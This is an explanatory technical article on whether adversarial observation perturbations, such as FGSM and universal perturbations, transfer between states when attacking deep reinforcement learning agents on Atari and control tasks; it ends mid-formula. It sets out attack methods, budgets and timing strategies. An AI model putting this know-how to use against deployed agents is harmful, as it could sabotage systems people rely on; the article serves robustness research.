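# Do adversarial perturbations transfer between states in deep reinforcement learning?

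## What is adversarial observation noise, and what does it mean for it to transfer between states?

Adversarial observation noise is a small change to what a reinforcement learning agent sees, calculated to make the agent act badly. Unlike ordinary noise, such as camera static, an attacker tailors it to the agent's neural network, and a change too faint for a person to notice can cut the agent's score by half or more. The attacker usually calculates the change for one state, such as a particular position of the ball and paddle in a video game. Transfer between states is the extent to which the same change still makes the agent act badly once the state is different.

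### The agent, its observations and its states

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation from its environment, picks an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has seen into an action. Its return is the total reward it collects over an episode, such as one full game. Training algorithms usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. Studies of attacks on game-playing agents mostly report the undiscounted score.

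In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the agent's policy. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) introduced one such network, the deep Q-network (DQN). It estimates an action value Q(s, a) for each available action a in state s, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent then takes the action with the highest value. Other algorithms train the network to output a probability for each action directly.

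Many experiments on this subject use Atari 2600 games, and most of them prepare the picture roughly as Mnih and colleagues did. The console produces colour frames of 210 by 160 pixels, 60 times a second. Mnih and colleagues turned each frame to greyscale and reduced it to 84 by 84 pixels. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going, so they stacked the last four processed frames into one input of 84 × 84 × 4, or 28,224 numbers. In a common set-up, the agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) counts the resulting stack as a history of 16 video frames, which is about a quarter of a second.

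In what follows, an observation is what the environment sends at one time step, in this case one processed frame. A state is the network's whole input, the stack of four frames. Usage varies, and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) reserves "state" for the true situation of the environment, which the agent may see only in part.

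The distinction matters to an attacker because successive states share three of their four frames, shifted by one place. Altering the whole state therefore means rewriting frames that the agent has already stored. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, object that this requires write access to the agent's memory, which they think few real attackers would have, so they alter only the newest observation. If an attacker adds the same change to every new observation, all four frames in the stack contain it after four steps.

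### The perturbation and its budget

When a perturbation η is added to the state s, the network receives s + η instead of s. The perturbation budget, ε, caps the size of η, which is commonly measured with either the L∞ norm or the L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, so no pixel can change by more than ε. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change some pixels more by changing others less.

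The same number represents a different perturbation budget in different norms. If each of d inputs changes by exactly ε, the perturbation's Euclidean length is ε√d. The Atari stack has 28,224 inputs, so changing each by 0.01 gives a length of 0.01 × 168 = 1.68.

The size of a perturbation budget also depends on the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one grey level of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. A budget of 0.01 is then about two and a half grey levels, and a budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one. Rounding to 8 bits would erase a perturbation as small as 0.001, so an attacker has to add it to the network's input after any such rounding.

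The standard quick way to calculate η is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from image classification. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined it as

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the input, θ the network's weights, y the correct label and J the loss, the number that training tries to push down. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. FGSM throws away everything but the sign and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction.

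Such tiny changes can matter because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated that if each input to a linear unit can change by at most ε, the best perturbation shifts the unit's output by εmn, where n is the number of weights and m is their average size. The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though ε stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the method to work.

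A game has no correct label, so y needs a substitute. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used the agent's own preferred action. If a* is the action to which the policy π gives the highest probability in state s, the loss is

J = −log π(a* | s)

and raising it makes a* less likely. DQN needs one more step. It takes its top action with certainty, so a small change to the input usually changes nothing and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore passed the Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities. They did this only to calculate the perturbation, and the agent went on choosing its top action as before.

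All this assumes that the policy plays well, so that making it choose a different action does harm. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, points out that the new action may be just as good as the original, or better. We can only tell whether the change did harm by measuring the reward.

### The attack that recomputes at every step

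Huang and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) using DQN and two algorithms that learn action probabilities directly, TRPO and A3C. They then froze the agents and attacked them. In the main experiments, the attack was white-box: the attacker could read the network's weights. At each time step, the attacker calculated an FGSM perturbation from scratch for the current state and added it to that state before the agent chose its action.

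In many cases an L∞ limit of 0.001 was enough to cut the return by 50% or more, averaged over ten games. DQN agents were the easiest to attack, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm), which lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. This caused the largest drops for the same ε. In one Pong frame, the best L1 perturbation was a fake ball, drawn lower than the real one. That fake ball would probably be of little use once the real ball had moved, but it is much less clear whether a faint pattern spread over the whole screen would stop working in other states.

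The paper did not test whether a perturbation would still work in a later state, since its experiments computed a new one every time. Later papers nonetheless tend to describe recomputation as a requirement. Hussenot and colleagues write that the method "has to craft a new attack at each time step". Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) say in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* that most earlier attacks need a different perturbation for every state. That is a fair account of how the attacks work, but it is not evidence that reusing a perturbation would have failed.

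Transfer matters in practice because an attacker who can reuse a perturbation only has to compute it once, in advance. Recomputing the perturbation with FGSM requires a forward and a backward pass through the network at every step, and the attacker has to see each state and finish the computation before the agent acts.

### Transfer between states is not transfer between models

In this field, "transfer" usually means transfer between models, not between states. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, defines transferability as the effect of an adversarial example on models other than the one used to generate it. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the word in much the same way for agents. Transfer between models matters for black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot read the target's weights and may train a stand-in network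 to compute the perturbations.

Huang and colleagues also attacked agents with perturbations calculated on other agents trained for the same game, sometimes with a different algorithm. The attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less about the target, but in most games they still substantially reduced its performance. The attacker computed each perturbation for the current state, using a different network's gradient. Transfer between states means applying a perturbation to the same network in a different state, so good results on one kind of transfer are only weak evidence about the other.

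Research on image classifiers has examined transfer both between models and between images. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes the two and covers only transfer between models. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed in 2014 that perturbations transfer between clean images because the direction of the change matters more than the exact starting point. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found single perturbations that caused a classifier to mislabel most natural images. These perturbations also worked well on other networks, so the same perturbation can transfer between both images and models.

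That is some reason to expect transfer between an agent's states as well, but not a strong one. A classifier gets a new image regardless of its earlier mistakes, and each mistake counts separately, while an agent's mistakes change what it sees next.

### Four kinds of reuse

A perturbation η calculated in state s transfers to state s′ if the policy picks a different action for s′ + η than for s′. How hard this is to achieve depends on which states s′ the attacker wants to affect and whether any different action is enough.

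The least demanding kind of transfer is reusing a perturbation over the next few frames, while the states still look much alike. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) calculated a new perturbation on every tenth frame of Pong and added the latest one to the frames in between.

It is much harder for a perturbation computed in one state to work in every other state. In Korkmaz's version, the attacker picks a random state from a random episode, computes a perturbation there, and adds it to every state of another episode, where the ball, the enemies and the scenery may all be in different positions.

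The attacker can also build a single perturbation from many states. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019) proposed using information from a few frames to make a perturbation for later ones, and one of their attacks averages the gradients of an episode's first few states. Tekgul and colleagues optimise over states recorded during a whole episode to produce a universal perturbation. This perturbation has to work across the same range of states as one computed from a single random state, but it draws on more information and is harder to prepare.

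Reuse is hardest when a fixed perturbation must produce a chosen action. Hussenot and colleagues calculate one mask in advance for each action in the game, and adding the mask for "left" should send the agent left whatever is on the screen. The other kinds of reuse only need to change the agent's preferred action. In an Atari game with 18 actions, any of the 17 other actions would count as success for them, while the mask must produce one specific action.

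### Flip rate and retained effect

The flip rate, which Tekgul and colleagues call the fooling rate, is the share of states in which the perturbation changes the chosen action. It is the most direct measure of transfer, but it also counts harmless changes. Kos and Song noted that Pong has six actions but only three distinct effects, so a flip from one action to its duplicate does nothing. For masks, the equivalent measure is the share of states in which the agent takes the action the attacker wanted.

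The return captures the damage, but a raw score does not tell how much of it the attacker gave up by reusing. For that one can compare the two attacks at the same budget:

retained effect = (clean return − return under the reused perturbation) ÷ (clean return − return under recomputed ones)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a Pong agent, whose score can range from −21 to 21, scores 20 without perturbations, −20 under recomputed perturbations and −10 under a reused one. The retained effect is (20 + 10) ÷ (20 + 20) = 0.75, so the reused perturbation did three quarters as much damage as the recomputed ones. Korkmaz reports a related measure, impact, which is the lost score divided by the score the agent would lose by taking the worst action in every state. Dividing the impact of a reused perturbation by that of recomputed ones gives the retained effect, because the shared denominator cancels.

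The retained effect can be 1 even if the reused perturbation changes far fewer actions than the recomputed ones. Pong scores cannot go below −21, and with a large perturbation budget both attacks may reach that minimum. The ratio can also exceed 1, because recomputing the perturbation at every step is not the most damaging attack possible. FGSM perturbations are computed to change the agent's current action, without accounting for the rest of the game.

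A large enough change of any kind to the observation will also ruin an agent's play. In Kos and Song's Pong experiments, random noise of up to 0.02 had little effect, but noise of up to 0.05 did severe damage. Korkmaz therefore counts a direction as sensitive only if a small step along it cuts the return sharply and a random step of the same length does not. Without that comparison, a high retained effect may only mean that the perturbation budget was too large.

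## Why can a perturbation that works in one state fail in another?

To change the agent's action, a perturbation has to make another action's value higher than that of the preferred one. How much it changes these values depends on how strongly the network responds to each pixel, which varies from state to state. A first-order approximation, which treats the network as linear over the short distance a small perturbation covers, is enough to show most of the ways a perturbation can fail in another state.

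### The flip condition

Let a* be the agent's preferred action in state s, and b some other action. The margin is the lead of a* over b:

m(s) = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, b)

Now take the gradient of the gap between the two actions with respect to the pixels:

w(s) = ∇ₛ [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a*)]

This vector has one entry per pixel and points in the direction in which b gains on a* fastest. A perturbation η brings b closer to a* by roughly w(s) · η, so the agent switches if, for at least one b,

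w(s) · η > m(s)

For a network that outputs probabilities, the same condition holds for the scores that go into its softmax.

In the Euclidean norm, the dot product is ‖w(s)‖ ‖η‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two vectors. The perturbation therefore has to be longer than

m(s) ÷ (‖w(s)‖ cos φ)

If the cosine is zero or negative, then to first order no perturbation in that direction works, however large. If η points in the same direction as w(s), the cosine is 1 and the required length is m(s) ÷ ‖w(s)‖, which is the distance from s to the boundary where the agent switches to b.

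Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a version of this for classifiers with two classes. Suppose that the attacker can only move inputs along one line, and that this line has a cosine of at least α with the gradient at nearly every input. If the gradients are strong enough and turn slowly enough, a budget of ε flips at least the inputs within αε/2 of the boundary, apart from a small share of exceptions. For convex functions, they also prove that if the cosine never exceeds α, the attacker cannot flip any input farther than αε from the boundary, so poor alignment has the same effect as a smaller budget.

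With two actions, an FGSM perturbation computed in state s follows the sign of w(s) at each pixel. In a new state s′, the perturbation helps the attack at pixels where the sign is the same and hinders the attack where the sign has reversed. If all pixels matter equally and 60% of the signs agree, the net effect is 60% − 40% = 20% of what a recomputed perturbation would achieve. At 50% agreement, there is no net effect.

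### What changes from state to state

The most obvious reason for failure is that w(s′) points in a different direction from w(s). The Atari networks that Huang and colleagues attacked use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. As long as the same units are active, the network's output is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant, and w for a given pair of actions stays the same. It changes only when some units switch on or off. Based on the layer sizes that Huang and colleagues give, their network has 9,248 such units.

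*Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) measures how often this happens as an agent moves. The researchers trained networks of 32 to 192 ReLUs on simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged "cheetah" run, and counted every change in the set of active units along the agent's path. Larger networks had more changes, and the number along the trained agent's path grew by about 50% during training. The cheetah's network also returned to earlier sets of active units, probably because running is cyclic. In such a task, a perturbation might stop working and then work again at the same point in the next stride.

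Cohan and colleagues did not measure how far the gradient turns at each change. One unit switching off may barely turn it, so gradients can stay similar even when the number of changes is high. Their networks were also much smaller than the Atari networks and received joint angles and speeds instead of pixels.

Huang and colleagues explain the success of FGSM by noting that deep networks often learn piecewise linear functions "with surprisingly large pieces". Those pieces may be large compared with a perturbation but small compared with the distance between two states. Changing every pixel of a single 84 by 84 frame by 0.001 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.084. Moving one white pixel one place to the side on a black background changes two pixels by 1 each, a distance of 1.41, which is about 17 times as large.

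Even if the gradient points the same way, the new state may have a larger margin or a weaker gradient, which puts its boundary farther away. For a DQN, the margin is the network's estimate of how much return the agent loses by taking b instead of a*. A perturbation that is barely large enough to change the action in a state where the choice hardly matters will therefore be too small in a state where it matters a lot.

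The agent may also prefer a different action in the new state. Suppose the attacker computes η in a state where a Pong agent is about to move up, and η favours moving down. In a state where the agent already prefers to move down, adding η strengthens that preference.

Finally, the linear approximation can break down between s′ and s′ + η. Kos and Song mapped an agent's actions around one Pong frame, using the FGSM direction as one axis and a random perpendicular direction as the other. The map showed small patches of different actions instead of one clean boundary, even after they merged buttons that do the same thing. A slightly longer or shifted step can therefore land on another action, or back on the original one. Some of the patchiness may be noise, though. The agent chose its actions at random according to their probabilities, and each point on the map shows the most common of only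 seven draws. When two actions are almost equally likely, seven draws may not show which is more likely.

### A worked example

A reused perturbation has to be larger, and how much larger depends on how much the gradients of different states have in common. A simple model shows how. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any trained agent.

Take a single frame of 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels and measure perturbations in the Euclidean norm. Let the gradient in each state, scaled to length 1, be

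u = √0.2 · c + √0.8 · z

Here c is a unit vector that all states share, and z is a unit vector with an independent random direction for each state. The shared part has squared length 0.2 and the state-specific part 0.8. In 7,056 dimensions, independent random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√7,056 = 1/84. I therefore treat the z's as perpendicular to each other and to c.

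The gradients of two different states then have a cosine similarity of 0.2, because only the shared parts overlap. If all states are equally far from their decision boundaries, a perturbation from one state must be 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 times as large to change the action in another state as in its own.

Averaging the gradients of several states does better, since the state-specific parts partly cancel. The average over n states has squared length 0.2 + 0.8/n, and its cosine with the gradient of a new state is

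0.2 ÷ √(0.2 + 0.8/n)

For ten states the cosine is about 0.38, so the attacker needs 2.6 times the budget. As n grows, the cosine approaches √0.2, or about 0.45, and the required budget falls to 2.2 times. The budget cannot fall further because no fixed perturbation can match the part of the gradient specific to the new state.

Suppose every state is 0.5 away from its boundary, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the frame, changes each pixel by 0.5/84, or about 1.5 of the 255 grey levels.

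| Direction of the perturbation | Cosine with the new state's gradient | Budget needed | Change per pixel, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new state's own gradient | 1 | 1× | 1.5 |
| Average over very many other states | 0.45 | 2.2× | 3.4 |
| Average over ten other states | 0.38 | 2.6× | 4.0 |
| One other state's gradient | 0.2 | 5× | 7.6 |
| Random | typically 1/84 | 84× | 128 |

The last row applies only to the half of random directions that point towards the boundary, and the linear approximation would be useless at that size anyway. But it shows that a perturbation from another state can be worse than a recomputed one and still much better than noise. It has to be five times as large as the recomputed perturbation, while a random one would have to be about 17 times as large again.

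Two experiments on this agent could give opposite answers on whether perturbations transfer, even if they differ only in the perturbation budget, ε. At 1.5 grey levels, only the recomputed perturbations flip the agent's actions, and they flip all of them. At 8 grey levels, the reused perturbation flips them all too.

Under this model, averaging should also matter most when the states have little in common. If the shared part had a squared length of 0.01, another state's perturbation would have a cosine of 0.01 and be no better than a random one. An average over very many states would still reach a cosine of √0.01 = 0.1, though it would need ten times the budget of a perturbation recomputed for each state. So even if single-state perturbations fail, another fixed perturbation might work. Several experiments have tried averages of this kind on real agents, whose states are not independent because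 successive frames look much alike.

An attacker should also test an averaged perturbation on states that were not used in the average. In the model, a perturbation averaged over ten states needs 2.6 times the budget in other states but only 1.9 times in those ten, because the average includes their gradients.

### Why perfect alignment is still not enough

The worked example assumes that the shared part always has the same sign, but the sign can differ between states, as a linear policy with two actions shows. Let Q(s, up) = w₁ · s and Q(s, down) = w₂ · s. The agent moves up when (w₁ − w₂) · s is positive and down when it is negative, so its decision boundary is a flat surface. All the gradients lie along one line, which looks like the best case for reusing a perturbation.

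But states on opposite sides of the boundary need opposite perturbations. The attacker has to move the state along w₂ − w₁ to turn "up" into "down", and along w₁ − w₂ to turn "down" into "up". A fixed η can do only one of these, so it flips the states on one side that are close enough to the boundary and pushes the states on the other side farther from it.

In a linear policy, adding η changes Q(s, up) by w₁ · η and Q(s, down) by w₂ · η, whatever the state. A fixed perturbation therefore adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each action's value. If the perturbation is large enough, the agent always takes the action with the biggest bonus.

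Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, make the same point about classifiers. A linear classifier with two classes has a universal direction, along which an attacker can fool it on every input by adding a vector to inputs on one side of the boundary and subtracting it from inputs on the other. The attacker therefore has to know which side each input is on. Adding the same vector to every input fools the classifier on only half of them if the classes are balanced. This difficulty doesn't arise in the results of Dohmatob and colleagues, who count only inputs that start on one side of the boundary.

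The ceiling on the flip rate depends on how often the agent takes each action. If our agent moves up in 70% of states, a fixed perturbation that favours "down" can flip at most 70% of them. If an agent uses 18 actions equally often, forcing one of them everywhere would flip 17 out of 18 states, so the ceiling matters much less. An attack with a low ceiling can still do harm. A Pong agent that only moves down will lose, even if "down" was the right choice half the time. Korkmaz uses a similar linear policy to prove that a fixed direction can be harmful when one action gives no reward in many important states.

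Deep networks are not linear, but fixed perturbations seem to have a similar effect on them. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded how image classifiers labeled the images of each class after a universal perturbation was added. Most classes were relabeled as one of a few "dominant labels", although the algorithm had not targeted any label. They suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the image space, which would make them easy to reach from many images.

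### The false ball in Pong

The L1 attack by Huang and colleagues produced a fake ball, a perturbation whose content clearly depends on the scene. The agent, a DQN, had been about to make a good move, but after the attack it missed the real ball and lost the point. The attack changes the pixels with the largest gradients as far as possible, within a total budget of ε times the number of inputs. If ε is 0.001, for example, the budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixels white, or seven in each of the four stacked frames.

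The flip condition depends on the state, so this perturbation should not carry over well. The gradient was large at those pixels because a ball slightly lower down would have called for a different move, given where the real ball and the paddle were. When the real ball is elsewhere, the pixels that matter are probably different, and w(s′) · η is small. If the real ball is now below the fake one, the fake ball may no longer make the agent more likely to move down.

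A white dot that stays near the bottom of the screen might still keep the agent moving the paddle down, like the fixed bonus in the linear policy. Huang and colleagues recomputed the perturbation at every step, so they did not test this.

Better evidence on how tightly perturbations depend on position comes from photographs. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) computed perturbations that each made a classifier assign a chosen label to a particular image. They then shifted each perturbation sideways or up and down and added it to the same image. After a shift of more than eight pixels, the classifier gave the chosen label only 10% of the time, which is chance level with ten labels. Perturbations optimised to work on many images kept part of their effect when shifted.

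In a game, the objects move while the perturbation stays in place, but the mismatch is much the same. The figure of eight pixels may not apply to Atari games, because the photographs were larger than Atari frames, most of a game's background does not move, and forcing a particular label is harder than causing any mistake.

### Boundary directions that many inputs share

Universal perturbations fool image classifiers on most photographs, even though photographs surely differ from each other more than two frames of Pong do. This is surprising because the points so far all suggest that reuse should work badly. To explain it, we need to know what a classifier's boundary has in common at such different images.

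Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to explain this by studying the boundary's orientation. For each image, they computed the smallest perturbation that changes the label. This perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary where it crosses. They scaled these vectors to length 1, made them the columns of a matrix and calculated its singular values, which show how the vectors are spread over different directions. The singular values fell off much faster than for random vectors, so most of these perpendicular directions lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels.

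To test whether this subspace matters, they picked a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors. At a Euclidean length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of a typical image, it fooled the classifier on 38% of new images. A completely random vector of the same length fooled it on 10%, and the optimised universal perturbation fooled it on 85%. They estimate that random noise would need a length of about 20,000 to fool the classifier on most images.

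When reused on other images, a perturbation computed for one randomly picked image did much worse than the universal perturbation of the same length. So did the sum of the perturbations for many images. Ordinary perturbations did not transfer well even though shared directions existed. One possible reason the sum did badly is that images on opposite sides of a boundary contribute opposite vectors, which cancel.

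Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) showed that if the decision boundary is locally flat and its perpendiculars at different inputs lie in an m-dimensional subspace, there is a universal direction along which the required perturbation length grows only with √m. For random noise, the required length grows with √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. In a linear policy with 18 actions, the perpendiculars span at most 17 dimensions, regardless of how many pixels the input has. But the attacker must still choose the perturbation's sign for each input, and in deep networks m was too large for the flat model to explain why universal perturbations are so small.

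In their second model, the boundary curves around an input, so a long enough sideways step crosses it in either direction and the attacker no longer has to know the sign. If many inputs share the directions in which the boundary curves this way, one fixed vector can flip the decision for most of them.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such directions in a small network trained on the CIFAR-10 images. They used 100 training images to find the directions with the highest average curvature, then combined these at random. The resulting vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images, at a fifth of the length that random noise would need. Vectors from the subspace of perpendiculars fooled it on far fewer. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) also found that different images largely share the curved directions, and a review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*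 (2020), uses them to explain universal perturbations.

Irregular curvature makes the effect of a reused perturbation hard to predict, but if many states share the same curvature, one fixed perturbation can work across them. This is the best argument for expecting transfer between states, though the experiments behind it all concern classifiers. Game states have more pixels in common than photographs do, which should help reuse, but the agent's choice often depends on the few pixels that differ.

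### Non-robust features

A second argument for transfer is based on the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the right label but are so faint that a tiny perturbation can reverse them. In their main experiment, they perturbed each training image towards a randomly chosen wrong label and then gave it that label. The new labels would look wrong to a person, but a new network trained on this data set still did well above chance on normal, correctly labelled images. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that are also useful on normal images.

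If agents learn in the same way, a faint pattern may correlate with a particular action throughout a game, and adding that pattern to the agent's input should push it towards that action in many states. Korkmaz interprets results on Atari agents in a similar way.

Park and colleagues found that this explanation fits universal perturbations less well than ordinary ones. When they repeated the experiment on images from ten classes, networks trained on ordinary perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy on normal images, and networks trained on universal ones reached 23.2%, where guessing would give 10%. Accuracy also fell as each perturbation had to work on more images, from 57.4% with 8 images to 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256. Most of the useful signal in an ordinary perturbation therefore disappears when the perturbation has to work on many inputs, as an attacker who reuses it would want it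 to.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges this account by questioning whether non-robust features are useful in the way that natural ones are. If they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. This distinction matters a lot for transfer between models, which have different weights, but less for transfer between states, because the agent has the same weights in every state and a blind spot could in principle affect many states.

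### No direct measurement

Measuring the cosine between w(s) and w(s′) for many pairs of a trained agent's states could settle much of this and would replace the invented 0.2 in the worked example with a measured value. No such measurement appears to have been published. Korkmaz infers shared directions from the agents' scores and actions and does not report the cosines.

*Angel or Demon* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in reinforcement learning agents, computes the cosine between gradients for pairs of states, but these are gradients with respect to the network's weights rather than the input pixels. They show whether learning from one state would change the network in the same way as learning from another. Two states can have similar weight gradients and still need quite different changes to their pixels.

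*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares the gradients with respect to pixels of two image classifiers with the same architecture, one trained by supervised learning and one by reinforcement learning. When noise was added to an image, the gradient's direction varied markedly more in the network trained by reinforcement learning. That network's gradient was also much shorter during an attack that repeats small gradient steps, with a length of about 0.1, compared with about 0.6 in the supervised network. If game-playing agents have equally unstable gradients, perturbations should transfer between their states less easily than the work on ordinary classifiers suggests. But this comparison covers small changes around single CIFAR-10 images, and a classifier trained with rewards differs greatly from an agent that plays a game.

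Averaging the cosines could also be misleading. In the linear policy with two actions, the average might be zero because half the pairs of gradients have a cosine of 1 and the other half −1, even though all the gradients lie on a single line. Researchers would have to report the results separately for each pair of preferred and alternative actions.

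## How does failure in some states affect the attack as a whole?

Even if we knew the gradients exactly, we would know only in which states a reused perturbation changes the agent's action, not how much reward the agent loses as a result. A perturbation that fails in nine states out of ten may reduce the reward almost as much as one that never fails, or it may not reduce it at all.

In *WMAttack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured both the share of actions changed and the resulting loss of reward for DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses it to choose actions. They recomputed the perturbations during the attack and searched for the strongest attack on each task. In Pong, the attack changed 32% of the actions and the agent lost nearly every point. In Seaquest, at the same nominal budget of 10 grey levels, it changed 65% of the actions, but the agent lost only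 about 28% of its score. The differences were even larger in simulated control tasks. When the agent had to swing up a two-link pendulum, changing 33% of its actions reduced its reward by 99%. When it had to reach for an easy target, changing 94% reduced its reward by 14%.

### Number of flips times cost of a flip

Let V(s) be the average return the agent collects from state s onwards without an attack, and Q(s, a) the average return if it takes action a first and nobody interferes afterwards. Both are true averages here, not the network's estimates. Making the agent take action a in state s then costs V(s) − Q(s, a), and over an episode

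lost return = average over attacked episodes of Σₜ [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

This is exact for undiscounted returns. On average, Q(sₜ, aₜ) equals the next reward plus V(sₜ₊₁), so every V except the first cancels, leaving the return without the attack minus the return under it.

If the agent always takes its top action, the terms are zero wherever that action stays the same. Therefore

lost return = average number of flips per episode × average cost of a flip

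The flip rate says nothing about the second factor, which can even be negative if the new actions happen to be better.

Suppose an agent must get all 30 decisions in a game right, and a reused perturbation flips each one independently with probability 0.1. The agent succeeds with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the perturbation makes it fail about 96% of the time. If recomputed perturbations flip all 30 decisions, the retained effect is 0.96, even though the reused perturbation flips only a tenth as many decisions on average. If each decision instead earns one point regardless of the others, the agent loses an average of 3 of the 30 points to the reused perturbation, and the retained effect is 0.1.

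Most tasks lie between these extremes. A Pong agent that misses the ball loses that point for good, but the game continues. A simulated robot that falls over may end the episode and lose all later reward.

The 96% figure also assumes that the decisions flip independently, which is unlikely with a fixed perturbation. The perturbation might flip all 30 decisions in one game out of ten, perhaps because of the scenery, and none in the other nine. Each decision still has a 0.1 chance of flipping, but the agent now fails in only 10% of games. If the perturbation instead flips exactly three of the 30 decisions in every game, the agent always fails. If each game also includes 270 decisions where a flip is harmless, a perturbation that flips 30 of those and no others has an overall flip rate of 10% but never makes the agent fail.

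There is some reason to expect that last case. A DQN's margin is its estimate of how much return the agent will lose if a decision is flipped, so a poorly aligned perturbation can only flip decisions where this estimated loss is small. Recomputed perturbations are better aligned, so they can also flip more important decisions. However, the estimates may be wrong, and they are based on the agent playing well afterwards, which a continuing attack prevents.

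### A few states matter much more than the rest

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether an attacker needs to attack at every step. Their attacker attacks only when the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions exceeds a threshold, with a softmax supplying the probabilities for DQN. In their Pong example, an attack while the ball is far from the paddle has no effect on the reward, but an attack as the ball approaches makes the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball.

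Across five Atari games, the timed attack did as much damage as a constant one while perturbing an average of 25% of the steps. A reused perturbation could therefore fail in three quarters of the states and still have a retained effect of 1, as long as it works in the quarter that the timed attack would target. The experiment does not show that working in a different quarter would be enough. The attacker also computed a new perturbation for each attacked step and aimed it at the agent's least preferred action, which is harder than making the agent switch to any other action.

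Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, needed far fewer steps. In one of their attacks, the attacker learns to predict the next few states, uses these predictions to test every short sequence of forced actions, and attacks if one of them leads to a bad enough state. In Pong and Breakout, a bad state is one where the paddle is far from a ball it is about to miss. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, it is one where the car is far from the centre of the road. Attacking two steps was enough in Pong and Breakout, and one in TORCS. The counts for Pong and Breakout appear to be per missed ball, not per game.

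In a rerun, the timed attack of Lin and colleagues needed 6 steps in Pong, 5 in Breakout and about 80 in TORCS. In TORCS it tended to strike on straight stretches, where the agent earns a lot of reward and strongly prefers one action but can easily recover from a mistake. Striking near a corner would have been more effective. A strong preference is therefore only a rough sign that a state matters. The same caution applies to Kos and Song's attack, which uses the network's value estimate to time its perturbations.

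In their second attack, a separate network learns when to attack and which action to force. It needed to attack one step against a simulated one-legged hopper, two against an inverted pendulum, three against a two-legged walker and five against a cheetah. In the standard versions of these tasks, the episode ends if the hopper, pendulum or walker falls, but the cheetah's episode doesn't end early. The results fit the idea that fewer attacked steps are needed when one error can end the episode, though four tasks are not much evidence.

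All of these attacks forced a chosen action at a chosen moment. An attacker with one fixed perturbation can choose the moment but not the action. Good timing will not help if the perturbation fails in the one or two states that matter.

### The best possible attack

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalized the attacker's problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor. Zhang and colleagues add a set B(s) for each state s, containing everything the attacker may show the agent in place of s, such as all images within ε of the real one. The attacker picks some ŝ from B(s), and the agent chooses its action as if it were in ŝ, but the environment transitions from the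 true state s.

If the agent's policy π is fixed, the return under the strongest attack satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

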